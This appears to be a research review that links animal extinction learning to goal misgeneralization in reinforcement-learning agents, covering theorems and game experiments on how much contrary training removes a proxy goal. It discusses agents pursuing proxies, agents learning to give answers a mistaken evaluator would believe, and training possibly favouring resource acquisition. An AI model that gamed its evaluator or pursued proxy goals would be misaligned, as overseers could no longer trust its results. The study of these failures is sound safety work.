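In *Behavioral and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Pavlovian and Instrumental Extinction Learning*, Bouton, Maren and McNally (2020) give the prevailing view that extinction depends on new inhibitory learning rather than "substantially on erasure". This learning affects behavior mainly in the context where the animal acquired it. Bouton had earlier compared an extinguished action to an ambiguous word, with an old meaning (the action brings a reward) and a new one (it doesn't). The animal retrieves the old meaning in most contexts, but needs the extinction context to retrieve the new one.

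This view leaves room for some erasure. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, show how partial erasure can arise in a standard model of learning about signals. The model gives every signal a strength *V*. The animal's expectation is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present, including the context, and after each trial every one of those strengths changes by

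Δ*V* = *r* × (outcome − expectation)

where *r* is a learning rate. Suppose a tone has come to predict a shock fully, so its strength is 1, and extinction begins in a new box with a strength of 0. The expectation is 1 and the outcome is 0, so both strengths fall. If they fall at the same rate, learning stops when the tone is at 0.5 and the box at −0.5, because the expectation is then 0. The animal has unlearned half of its fear, and the box, now a safety signal, hides the other half. Further trials in that box change nothing. In a different box, the tone alone produces an expectation of 0.5 and the fear returns.

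The same arithmetic, applied to lever pressing, fits the experiment with tripled extinction fairly well. As extinction proceeds, responding falls in both boxes, but the gap between them doesn't close. However, the model also predicts that the extinction box, because its strength is negative, will reduce fear of other signals. Bouton and Swartzentruber, among others, looked for this effect and didn't find it. Many researchers therefore think the animal uses the box to work out which relationship currently holds, as a reader uses context to interpret an ambiguous word.

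Some procedures seem to undo more of the original learning. If the experimenter presents two fully trained signals together during extinction, the expectation starts at 2 instead of 1, and in the example each signal would fall to about 0.33 instead of 0.5. In line with this, *The effects of compound stimulus extinction and inhibition of noradrenaline reuptake* reports that rats working for sugar or alcohol showed less recovery when signals for the reward had appeared together during extinction. In the same study, some rats received atomoxetine, a drug that prolongs the action of noradrenaline in the brain, before extinction. They later responded less in both the extinction and training contexts, although renewal still occurred.

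*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a different approach, making shocks steadily rarer instead of stopping them all at once. If the shocks stop abruptly, the animal may conclude that it is in a new situation and store a separate memory. If the change is gradual, the animal has less reason to separate the two periods and may revise the original memory. Mixing contrary cases with ordinary ones in training might have a similar advantage over a separate corrective phase, but this result concerns fear of a signal rather than a rewarded action.

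### Extinction in several places

If suppression depends on the place where the animal learned it, extinguishing the action in several places should help. In the model above, extinction in one box leaves the tone at 0.5. Full extinction in a second box would lower that to 0.25, and in a third to 0.125, so fear in an unfamiliar box would then be a quarter of what it is after extinction in one box.

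Paskewitz and colleagues cite a fear experiment in which animals that had extinction in three contexts showed less fear in a new one than animals that had it in a single context. Chao (2024) writes that numerous studies have found that extinction in several contexts reduces the likelihood and size of relapse. But a 2006 paper by Bouton and three colleagues is titled *Extinction in multiple contexts does not necessarily make extinction less vulnerable to relapse*. The benefit therefore appears in some experiments but isn't assured, and its size probably depends on how much the new context resembles the old ones.

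According to Chao, limited research suggests that animals relapse more after extinction if they learned the response in several contexts. *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal of instrumental behaviour* reports this for rewarded actions, and also finds stronger renewal after longer training. A habit that was rewarded for a long time in many settings should therefore need extinction in more settings to keep it from returning.

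### Rewarding an action only some of the time

Animals usually take longer to give up an action that was rewarded only sometimes than one that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. *Affective–associative two-process theory* summarizes one explanation, in which giving up depends on how many expected rewards fail to arrive. Ten unrewarded presses are ten missing rewards for a rat that used to earn a pellet with every press, but only one for a rat that earned a pellet with 1 press in 10. Even while the second rat was still earning pellets, any given ten presses would all have gone unrewarded about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), so it has little evidence that anything has changed.

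Other explanations concern what the animal has learned to do after a missed reward. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes frustration theory, in which partly rewarded animals learn to keep responding while frustrated, and sequential theory, in which they learn that a run of failures leads to a reward. *Avian Emotions* adds that extinction seems more like training to an animal used to missing rewards. The effect is widespread, but *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* reports that toads crossing a runway to reach water gave up sooner if they had been rewarded only part of the time.

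Decorrelating training with a small share of distinguishing levels also reinforces the habit intermittently, since running right in CoinRun still earns the reward in most levels. An agent that couldn't tell the levels apart would have good reason to keep running right. But the CoinRun agent can see the coin, whereas a rat on an intermittent schedule usually can't tell which press will be rewarded.

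Persistence is also different from habit. Thrailkill and colleagues, whose rats could earn pellets only while a tone was on, later varied how reliably the tone brought one. If every tone brought at least one pellet, pressing became insensitive to devaluation. If only half the tones did, pressing remained goal-directed, although the number of rewarded presses was the same. Only about half the tones in their earlier experiment brought a pellet, which may be why those rats remained sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* proposes that animals stop attending to an action once its reward becomes predictable. Uncertain rewards may therefore keep an action goal-directed and still make it slow to extinguish. Reliability no longer affected habit formation when the cue was the lever sliding into the box, perhaps because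 that cue is more noticeable than a tone.

### Free rewards and punishment compared with extinction

Researchers have mostly looked for relapse after extinction, not after contingency degradation. In Perez and Dickinson's model, extinction weakens a habit more than free rewards do, but the model has no term for context, so it can't account for renewal.

Fear experiments suggest the opposite. Paskewitz and colleagues describe one in which the tone no longer predicted a shock, but the animals still received shocks at other times. This reduced ABA renewal compared with ordinary extinction. In their model, a box where shocks still occur can't easily become a safety signal, so the tone has to lose more of its own strength. The extra shocks also slowed the return of fear when the tone and shock were paired again. But they slowed the learning of fear to a new signal too, so slow relearning alone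 would be poor evidence that the old fear was gone. Whether free food has the same effect on lever pressing is an open question.

Punishing an action doesn't prevent relapse either. Rats that stop pressing a lever because each press brings a shock may start again after free rewards, after a delay or in a different context, as they do after extinction. A penalty may therefore suppress a habit quickly but leave it in place in other contexts.

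Free rewards can also change whether an action is habitual or goal-directed. Bouton and colleagues trained rats until pressing was habitual, then gave them a different kind of pellet for one session. Afterwards their pressing was sensitive to devaluation again. Eating an unrelated food for half an hour just before the test had the same effect. Contingency degradation also involves unexpected rewards, so using it to test for a habit may turn the habit back into a goal-directed action.

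## What theory says about how much contrary experience is needed

Animal experiments show that the effect of contrary experience depends on where and how the animal gets it, but they don't give a formula for how much is needed. For artificial agents, researchers have defined the problem precisely enough to prove when training can leave a proxy goal in place and, for an idealized learner, how many episodes it takes before a better policy prevails. None of these results yet gives trainers a number they can rely on in practice.

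### Exact definitions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1. Write *V*(π, θ) for the average return that a policy π earns in a level θ under the intended goal. Its regret in that level is

*G*(π, θ) = (highest *V* that any policy achieves in θ) − *V*(π, θ)

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal gets a return on the intended goal that is more than *C* below the maximum.

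Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese, and walls cut off the corner but not the cheese. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies, including going to the cheese and standing still, are equally good for the proxy goal. The level counts as distinguishing because at least one of these policies, standing still, misses the cheese. But whether the mouse loses reward there depends on what it does when it can't reach the corner.

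The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Friedl and colleagues use the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for the extreme case in which training provides no evidence to distinguish two goals, because both have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. Their result on misgeneralization applies when the goals also diverge substantially somewhere outside training, meaning that every policy that is best for the proxy goal does very badly by the intended one.

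Under this definition, even very rare distinguishing levels remove the ambiguity, because they make pursuing the proxy slightly suboptimal. But removing the ambiguity doesn't always help. Suppose a trainer adds levels where walls cut off the cheese but not the corner. Every policy earns 0 there, so all are optimal for getting the cheese, but only some are optimal for reaching the corner. This difference removes the ambiguity, yet a mouse that heads for the corner still never loses reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' one-sided definition correctly classes these levels as non-distinguishing.

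### How a rare failure passes as near-optimal

Standard reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training levels. Since training is finite, it usually ends with a policy that is only within some tolerance ε of the best one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if α is no larger than ε, some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment, and its average return there falls short of the best by more than β × *C*.

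The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the policy's average loss is at most α, which is at most ε.

For example, suppose the cheese is worth 1 and is away from the corner in 1 level out of 100, so α = 0.01. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the cheese in 99 levels out of 100, for an average of 0.99. If ε = 0.02, any policy that averages at least 0.98 is good enough, so this one passes. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, the same mouse earns 0.

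The theorem establishes only that this outcome is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which of the acceptable policies a training method tends to find. Nor does an α above ε guarantee that the agent is safe. If a policy's average regret over all training levels is at most ε, its average regret on the distinguishing levels alone can be as high as ε/α, up to the maximum of 1. With ε = 0.02, this gives:

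| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | Average loss from always following the proxy | Within the tolerance? | Highest average regret on distinguishing levels that the tolerance allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.04 |

At α = 0.1, the tolerance rules out a mouse that always goes to the corner. But it still allows one that fails in a fifth of the distinguishing levels, perhaps all those where the cheese is along the bottom wall. Adding more distinguishing levels gradually reduces the amount of failure that can go unnoticed.

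Choosing α this way requires knowing ε, which depends on the algorithm, the network and the length of training. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' own experiments, the share needed ranged from about 1% to about 10%, depending on the game.

### Training for the worst case

The second theorem uses worst-case regret instead of average regret. An adversary, a second process that has access to the agent's policy, picks the mix of levels where the agent's regret is highest. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary picks only levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's regret is 1. A tolerance of 0.02 on worst-case regret therefore excludes that policy, even though its average loss in training was only 0.01.

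The theorem covers any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. In deployment, such a policy earns within ε of the best possible return, whatever the mix of levels. The share α doesn't appear in this guarantee.

The proof has two steps. First, the adversary could have picked the deployment mix, so the agent's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. Second, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0, because an agent that can see which level it is in can act optimally in each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible mix must nearly minimize worst-case regret, however it was trained.

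Real adversaries don't always find the worst mix, but the guarantee weakens only by the amount they fall short. If the adversary always finds a mix whose regret is within 0.1 of the worst, a tolerance of 0.02 guarantees regret of at most 0.12.

The adversary should choose levels for high regret, not low return. An adversary that minimized return could keep picking levels where the cheese is walled off, because every policy earns 0 there, and the mouse would learn nothing. Regret in those levels is also 0, so an adversary looking for high regret would skip them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training to maximize worst-case return can still produce goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little return to any policy.

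The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't tell levels apart. Suppose a prize is behind one of two identical doors and the agent has time to open only one. It can do no better than guess, so it can't get its worst-case regret below 0.5. It then has no incentive to get its regret below 0.5 in any other level, even where it could reach 0. This matters for useful subgoals such as keys, where the agent has to see whether any chests are left. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a stricter objective, along lines that Beukman and colleagues proposed.

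The two assumptions behind the remedy also limit this theorem. The adversary can pick only levels that the trainer can produce. If every such level contains keys and chests, the theorem guarantees nothing about shields, money, or any other means that never becomes useless in those levels.

The reward must also be correct in the levels that the adversary picks. In a level with the wrong reward, an agent that does the right thing appears to have high regret, so the adversary would tend to pick that level often. Friedl and colleagues generalize their code-checking example by proving that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent will give the answers the evaluator would believe. That outcome is possible but not certain if the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training. Including distinguishing levels with the wrong reward can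 therefore be worse than including none.

### How long a simple policy stays ahead

Neither theorem shows how the outcome depends on the amount of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with singular learning theory. This branch of statistics uses geometry to study models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior.

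They analyse an idealized learner that keeps every possible setting of the network under consideration and gives each one a weight. After *n* episodes, the weight of a setting is proportional to its starting weight times exp(−*n* × estimated regret). A policy can gain weight by having low regret. It can also gain weight by being simple, in the sense that a large region of nearby settings performs almost as well. Elliott and colleagues measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which is lower for simpler policies. The total weight of a region around a policy depends on its free energy, which is approximately

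*F* = *n* × *G* + λ × log *n*

where *G* is the policy's average regret and log is the natural logarithm. The learner puts most of its weight where *F* is lowest. The regret term grows in proportion to *n* and the complexity term grows much more slowly, so a simple policy with some regret can lead early on and lose to a more complex, better policy later. The lead changes at a critical number of episodes *n*\*, where

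*n*\* / log *n*\* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

To see how this depends on α, suppose following the proxy loses half the return in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere, so the difference in regret is 0.5α. Suppose also that the policy pursuing the intended goal is more complex by 20.

| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | Difference in regret | Critical number of episodes (*n*\*) | Distinguishing episodes among them |
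|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 500 | about 250 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | about 3,230 | about 320 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | about 42,600 | about 430 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | about 527,000 | about 530 |

These numbers are illustrative, since the 20 is arbitrary and the calculation assumes that the difference in complexity doesn't change with α. On those assumptions, the number of distinguishing episodes matters much more than their share. If these episodes become 500 times rarer, the learner needs only about twice as many, although the training run has to be about 1,000 times as long.

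This is compatible with the first theorem, in which a small enough α always allows the proxy policy, if the tolerance shrinks as training goes on. In the free-energy account, the simpler policy is favored as long as its extra regret is below 20 × log *n* / *n*, which is about 0.018 after 10,000 episodes and 0.0023 after 100,000. At α = 0.01 the proxy policy's extra regret is 0.005, so it would still be favored after 10,000 episodes but not after 100,000.

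*n*\* should not be read as a forecast, for several reasons. The formula leaves out smaller terms, and different starting weights could delay the change or prevent it. For policies that are not optimal, including the proxy policy, the formula also depends on a technical condition that has to be checked case by case. Most importantly, nobody has yet worked out how the idealized learner relates to ordinary training, as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge. The idealized learner weighs all policies at once, while a real agent improves one policy using episodes that come mostly from that policy, so it may never try the alternative.

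### Stages of learning in an empty grid

Elliott and colleagues tested the broader prediction that training moves in steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. They used a simplified version of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese maze, an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. The mouse starts in a random cell and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by γ for each step after the first. With γ = 0.98, the cheese is worth 0.83 after 10 steps and 0.68 after 20.

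The cheese was in a random cell in a share α of the levels and in the top left corner in the rest. (A random cell is the corner about once in 121 times, so α is very slightly higher than the true share of distinguishing levels.) The agent was a convolutional network, a type commonly used for images, trained with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that follows them. The mouse and cheese can be placed in only 14,520 ways, so the researchers could calculate the agent's regret exactly instead of estimating it from sample runs.

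At intermediate values of α, the mouse's behaviour typically stayed the same for long periods and then changed quickly. It began with random moves and soon reached the first of these stages:

- **Phase 1:** The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- **Phase 2b:** It takes a shortest path to the corner, choosing one that passes through the cheese if there is one.
- **Phase 3:** It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

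The researchers also defined a phase 2a, in which the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner and ignores the cheese. They assigned a policy to a phase automatically if its action probabilities were close enough to the phase's definition.

Phase 2b shows a proxy that has absorbed some of the intended goal. The mouse responds to the cheese only if the cheese is on the way to the corner. If the cheese is below the mouse or to its right, the mouse walks away from it. A trainer who tested the mouse only with cheese above and to the left could easily conclude that it had learned the right goal.

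At the lowest value, α = 0, the mouse goes to the corner wherever the cheese is, as in the earlier maze experiments. At the highest, α = 1, it has no reason to favour the corner, and the corner-seeking phases don't appear.

In between, the researchers trained 14 or 15 agents at each combination of α = 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 and γ = 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99. All agents entered phase 1 early at every setting. At γ = 0.99, agents trained with α = 0.6 or 0.7 skipped phase 2b and went straight from phase 1 to phase 3, as did some agents trained with α = 0.7 and γ = 0.98. This fits the idea that more distinguishing levels make a halfway policy less attractive.

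For agents that did pass through phase 2b, a higher α delayed their arrival. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of training steps between phase 1 and phase 2b as

−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

The formula was never off by more than 9.1%. At γ = 0.98, it gives about 850 steps for α = 0.4 and 1,060 for α = 0.7. The researchers expected a higher α to give the mouse more reason to leave phase 1, which on its own would suggest fewer steps. A plausible explanation is that a mouse that moves only up and left often misses cheese in a random cell, so with a higher α, more of its episodes end without reward, and this form of REINFORCE learns nothing from them. If so, contrary experience can slow learning before the agent is skilled enough to benefit from it.

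The complexity estimates came from another 25 agents trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. Average complexity was about 28 in phase 1, 126 in phase 2b and 329 in phase 3, rising sharply at each transition as regret fell. Complexity declined slowly during phase 3 while behaviour hardly changed, apparently because training found simpler ways to represent the same policy.

These results support the predicted order, with simple policies first and better ones later. They are weaker evidence for the formula for *n*\*, because the researchers chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 to maximize the number of runs with two transitions. They also didn't try the small values of α where goal misgeneralization is most likely. The measured difference between phases 2b and 3 is about 200, ten times the figure assumed in the table. With that difference and the same regret gap, the critical number of episodes at α = 0.1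 would be about 42,600 instead of 3,230, including about 4,260 distinguishing ones.

Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning might apply to acquiring resources. The best policy for a large set of varied tasks would identify each task and use the strategy it requires. "Get resources first" may be much simpler to represent than all those strategies, so training could favour it even if it earns somewhat less reward. They did not test this, but it implies that training away a means that helps in many different tasks would take more contrary experience than training away a habit of going to a corner of a maze.

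### Means that were not in training

The two theorems don't establish whether the lesson extends to a means held out of training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat this as a sampling problem. They describe the intended behaviour as a large collection of requirements, each with its own error measure and range of situations, and a maximum acceptable error. One requirement might be to leave surplus keys alone, and another to stop collecting shields once the monsters are gone. Trainers train on some requirements and test on new ones drawn at random.

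Their motivation is similar to the first theorem. A self-driving model can lower its average error by predicting routine trips slightly better while handling rare hazards worse. They therefore measure the share of requirements that a model fails, so that exceeding one requirement can't make up for failing another.

A trainer can calculate how much testing a finished model needs. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, and the trainer wants to detect a model whose error exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 5% of all requirements. The trainer draws 120 new requirements, tests the model in 35 situations for each, and accepts it only if it passes every one. A model that bad would have at most a 5% chance of passing. To detect failures on over 1% of requirements, the trainer needs to draw 600. The number of requirements needed is inversely proportional to the share of failures the trainer wants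 to detect.

Measuring how much success on the training requirements overstates success on new ones takes much more testing. The number of new requirements needed grows with 1 divided by the square of the permitted error, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, their simplest method uses about 14,000 new requirements.

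The test applies to one fixed model, so a trainer who uses the failures to retrain the model has to draw fresh requirements before testing it again. The test also covers only requirements that could have been drawn, so it can't detect a harmful means that nobody included. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent propose requirements, but they point out that the agent might share blind spots with the model under test.

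They also propose a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements the model fails. If a single model could meet all the requirements with some margin, and each round of training finds a good model for the current weights, the method produces a set of models that, used in random rotation, meets every training requirement on average. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of requirements.

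That guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua can bound how many training requirements are enough to extend it to others, but only in restricted cases, such as choosing from a finite list of candidate models. They leave the question open for large neural networks, so trainers can't yet use theory to work out how many means to cover before an agent will also give up those left out of training.

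## Game experiments that vary how often the habit fails

Trainers can't yet work out from theory how much contrary experience an agent needs, but researchers have measured it in several games. They train a series of agents that differ mainly in how often the habit fails during training, then test them all in levels where it usually fails. In one game, changing about 1% of the training levels was enough. In another, agents kept the habit unless the prize had appeared across a large part of the maze during training.

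### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, from the Procgen collection of arcade-style games with program-generated levels. Their agents learned from the screen image by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that keeps each change to the policy small. By default, training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. At one extreme, the coin was always beside the wall at the right end of the level. For the other agents, the coin was at a random reachable spot in some share of the levels, and that share increased from agent to agent.

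The researchers counted it as a failure of skill when an agent died or got stuck in the levels it had trained on. They counted goal misgeneralization in levels with randomly placed coins, when the agent reached the right-hand end without the coin. Agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and larger shares reduced the misses further. If training used the usual 100,000 levels, 2% would be about 2,000 levels, which the agent would have played repeatedly.

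Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, so their result doesn't establish that 2% is the minimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say the 2% share prevents goal misgeneralization, which is somewhat too strong, since agents trained with randomly placed coins in more of their levels did better still.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method (V-MPO), a network with memory, almost 100 million training levels and ten random seeds. They varied how far the coin could be from the right end instead of how often it moved. When they allowed coins in the rightmost 20% of the level, the agents also went for coins anywhere else.

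In that experiment, the coin's possible positions were a tenth of the level apart, so it was equally likely to be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. It was therefore away from the end in about two-thirds of the levels, much more than 2%, though never by more than a fifth of the level. Nobody has combined the two designs, so it is unknown whether moving the coin a short way in 2% of levels would be enough.

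The agents in the replication approached coins in the first 80% of a level, although they had never seen one there. One plausible reason is that "go to the coin" is a simpler rule than "run to the last fifth of the level, then go to the coin", and both earn the same reward in training. If so, the agents' bias towards simple rules favoured the intended goal.

### Coins collected in passing

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect many coins by accident, because they often lie in its path, so a raw success rate can mislead. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) followed Langosco and colleagues' procedure, training an agent with the coin always at the right end, and then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but that rate alone doesn't show that it had partly learned the right goal.

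But a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. With so many test levels, that difference is too large to be luck in the choice of levels, but it doesn't show that the agent was steering towards coins. The agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, so it probably got further and ran into more coins. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

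A fairer baseline is the same agent in levels where the coin is invisible. Its skill is the same in both cases, so any difference must come from seeing the coin. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin always at the end earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues found a small difference. Even their agent trained without randomly placed coins missed the coin somewhat less often when it was visible, which suggests a weak attraction to coins.

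Success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the baseline depends on how the researchers define it and where the coins are in the test levels. Armstrong and colleagues report that their scores differ considerably from Langosco and colleagues' for this reason. The most informative measure is how far an agent exceeds its own baseline.

### Moving the cheese a little way from the corner

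Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the habit failed in their maze, where a mouse looks for cheese. They placed the cheese at random within a region at the upper right corner, rather than always in the corner itself, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16 over a series of agents. They then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

The agents did better after training with larger regions, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since going to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy in training. They don't give an exact size at which the agents stopped using the proxy.

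The result looks even stranger when we count distinguishing levels. If the size is the side of a square, and we ignore walls, the cheese is away from the exact corner in about 3 levels out of 4 at size 2 and about 15 out of 16 at size 4, far more than 2%. But these levels only penalize the policy "go to the exact corner". A mouse that goes to the upper right area and then looks for the cheese has no regret in any of them, apart from small detours. In the grid without inner walls, Elliott and colleagues' mice settled for a time on a similar compromise. A trainer therefore has to consider which nearby proxies the new levels would still reward, as well as the one the agent follows now.

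It isn't clear why a narrow range of positions was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze. Approaching a nearby coin in CoinRun takes much the same few moves anywhere in the level, whereas reaching cheese on the far side of a maze takes a route the mouse never had to find in training. The mouse may therefore have lacked practice as well as the right goal.

### Keys, shields and trees

Langosco and colleagues adapted their game Keys and Chests from Heist, another Procgen game. The means here is collecting keys, a subgoal the agent needs because only keys open chests. Agents trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them when half were useless. Agents come across keys before they can open any chest, so collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal. This may be why they learned to collect every key.

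The mistake occasionally took up the rest of an episode. The game displays the keys an agent is carrying at the top right of the screen, and some agents that already had the keys they needed kept trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests.

Langosco and colleagues showed the failure but didn't vary the share of levels with surplus keys, so their experiment doesn't show what share would correct it. Shah and colleagues varied the length of training episodes in a game with a similar subgoal, collecting shields that protect an agent from monsters while it collects apples. They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, on a 14-by-14 grid that started with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Only the agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

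Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests that they had stopped seeking them. Longer episodes gave them more time in a world where shields no longer helped, but they still collected shields while monsters were around, when shields were useful. Agents trained on 25-step episodes overvalued shields but still ate some apples, so the habit was a matter of degree.

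Sometimes an agent's own actions produce the experience that contradicts its habit. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earned 1 point for each tree it chopped down, on a grid with room for ten trees. New trees grew faster when more were standing. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 29% with nine standing, about 17% with three and one in a million with none. The game never restarted, and the agent learned as it played.

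At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always increased its reward. As it improved, it cleared most of its grids completely and then got almost no reward for a long time. After that, it eventually learned to chop only when there were at least seven trees. When Shah and colleagues set the chance of regrowth on an empty grid to zero, the agent still destroyed all the trees and they could not grow back, so training an agent on its own mistakes works only if it can recover from them.

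### Three small mazes with a controlled dose

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games that allow a more systematic comparison. Each takes place on a 13-by-13 grid with walls on about a quarter of the squares. A mouse moves up, down, left or right for at most 128 steps.

- **Cheese in the Corner:** The mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and in a random place in distinguishing ones.
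- **Cheese on a Dish:** The mouse earns 1 for the cheese, which sits on a dish in ordinary levels. Distinguishing levels place the dish and the cheese independently. Touching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the wrong one gets no second chance.
- **Keys and Chests:** The mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

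These labels are approximate. For example, about 7% of the random-cheese levels in Cheese in the Corner have no route to the cheese, so they don't reward the mouse for changing its behaviour. The share of levels that reward a change is therefore slightly lower than α, the nominal share of distinguishing levels.

The researchers used PPO to train agents on levels drawn at random from a fixed mixture, a method called domain randomization. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and also trained agents with α = 0 and α = 1 for comparison. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese games and 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

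In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, agents misgeneralized until α reached about 10%, while about 1% was enough in Cheese on a Dish. The 10% figure is less certain than it looks because the researchers tested no values between 10% and 100%. Training with 20% or 30% might have improved the agents further.

The researchers also tested the low-scoring agents in ordinary levels to check whether they had just lost their skills, and the agents did well. In the distinguishing levels, these agents reached the corner or the dish often, or carried more keys than they could use, so they were using their skills to pursue a proxy instead of the intended goal.

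In Keys and Chests, an agent trained only on levels with surplus keys (α = 1) had the opposite problem and did poorly in levels with few keys and many chests. When a means is sometimes useful, a trainer can therefore include too many levels where it doesn't pay off. By contrast, in the corner and dish experiments, agents trained with α = 1 still did well in ordinary levels.

### Why the doses differ

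| Game and source | Training | What the researchers varied | Dose that worked | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | PPO, 200 million steps | Share of levels with a random coin | 2% gave a large improvement, and more helped further | How often the agent reached the end without the coin |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | V-MPO, up to 500,000 updates | Range of coin positions | Rightmost 20% (coin moved in about two-thirds of levels) | Average reward with coins anywhere |
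| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | PPO, 200 million steps | Size of the cheese region, 1 to 16 | "Quite large", no exact size given | Performance with cheese anywhere |
| Apples and shields, Shah and colleagues | V-MPO, at least 3 billion steps | Episode length of 25, 100 or 200 steps | 100 steps | Apples and shields collected in 200 steps |
| Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | PPO, 200 million steps | α from 0.00001 to 0.1 | About 10% | Average return in distinguishing levels |
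| Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | PPO, 200 million steps | α from 0.00001 to 0.1 | About 1% | Average return in distinguishing levels |
| Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | PPO, 400 million steps | α from 0.00001 to 0.1 | About 10% | Average return in distinguishing levels |

Differences in how much reward the mouse loses by following the proxy probably explain part of the variation. In Cheese on a Dish, a mouse that touches the dish first loses the whole reward. In Keys and Chests, collecting surplus keys mostly delays the mouse, and each step of delay reduces a reward by only 0.1%. A mouse that opens each chest 40 steps late because it collected surplus keys still earns about 96% of the best possible return. If 10% of levels are like this, the habit reduces its average return by 0.4%. In Cheese on a Dish, always going to the dish reduces the average return by about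 1% even when only 1% of levels are distinguishing. The habit causes large losses in Keys and Chests only when the mouse runs out of time before opening the chests.

The size of the loss doesn't explain why Cheese in the Corner required a dose ten times as large as Cheese on a Dish, because a mouse that stays in the corner also loses the whole reward. The visibility of the proxy doesn't explain it either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish easy to learn by repeating its position in six layers of the mouse's input, while the cheese had only one. If an easier proxy always needed a larger dose, Cheese on a Dish should have needed more than it did.

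A more likely explanation is how much the agent still has to learn. A mouse that follows the dish can already find its way to an object anywhere in the maze, so it only has to switch to a different object. A mouse that always goes to the top left corner has practised routes only to that corner, so it has to learn to reach other places before it can benefit from contrary levels. CoinRun resembles the dish case, since running and jumping towards a coin takes the same skills as running and jumping to the right. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

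The length of training also matters, because a small share of a long run can contain a lot of contrary experience. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' setup the mouse got a new level about every 128 steps, so 200 million steps contain about 1.6 million levels. This allows a rough count of the distinguishing levels that a mouse saw in Cheese on a Dish:

| α | Steps of training | Distinguishing levels seen (approximate) | Result |
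|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 16,000 | Agents went to the cheese |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 1,600 | Agents misgeneralized |
| 0.1% | 1,500 million | 12,000 | Misgeneralization gradually disappeared during the extra training |
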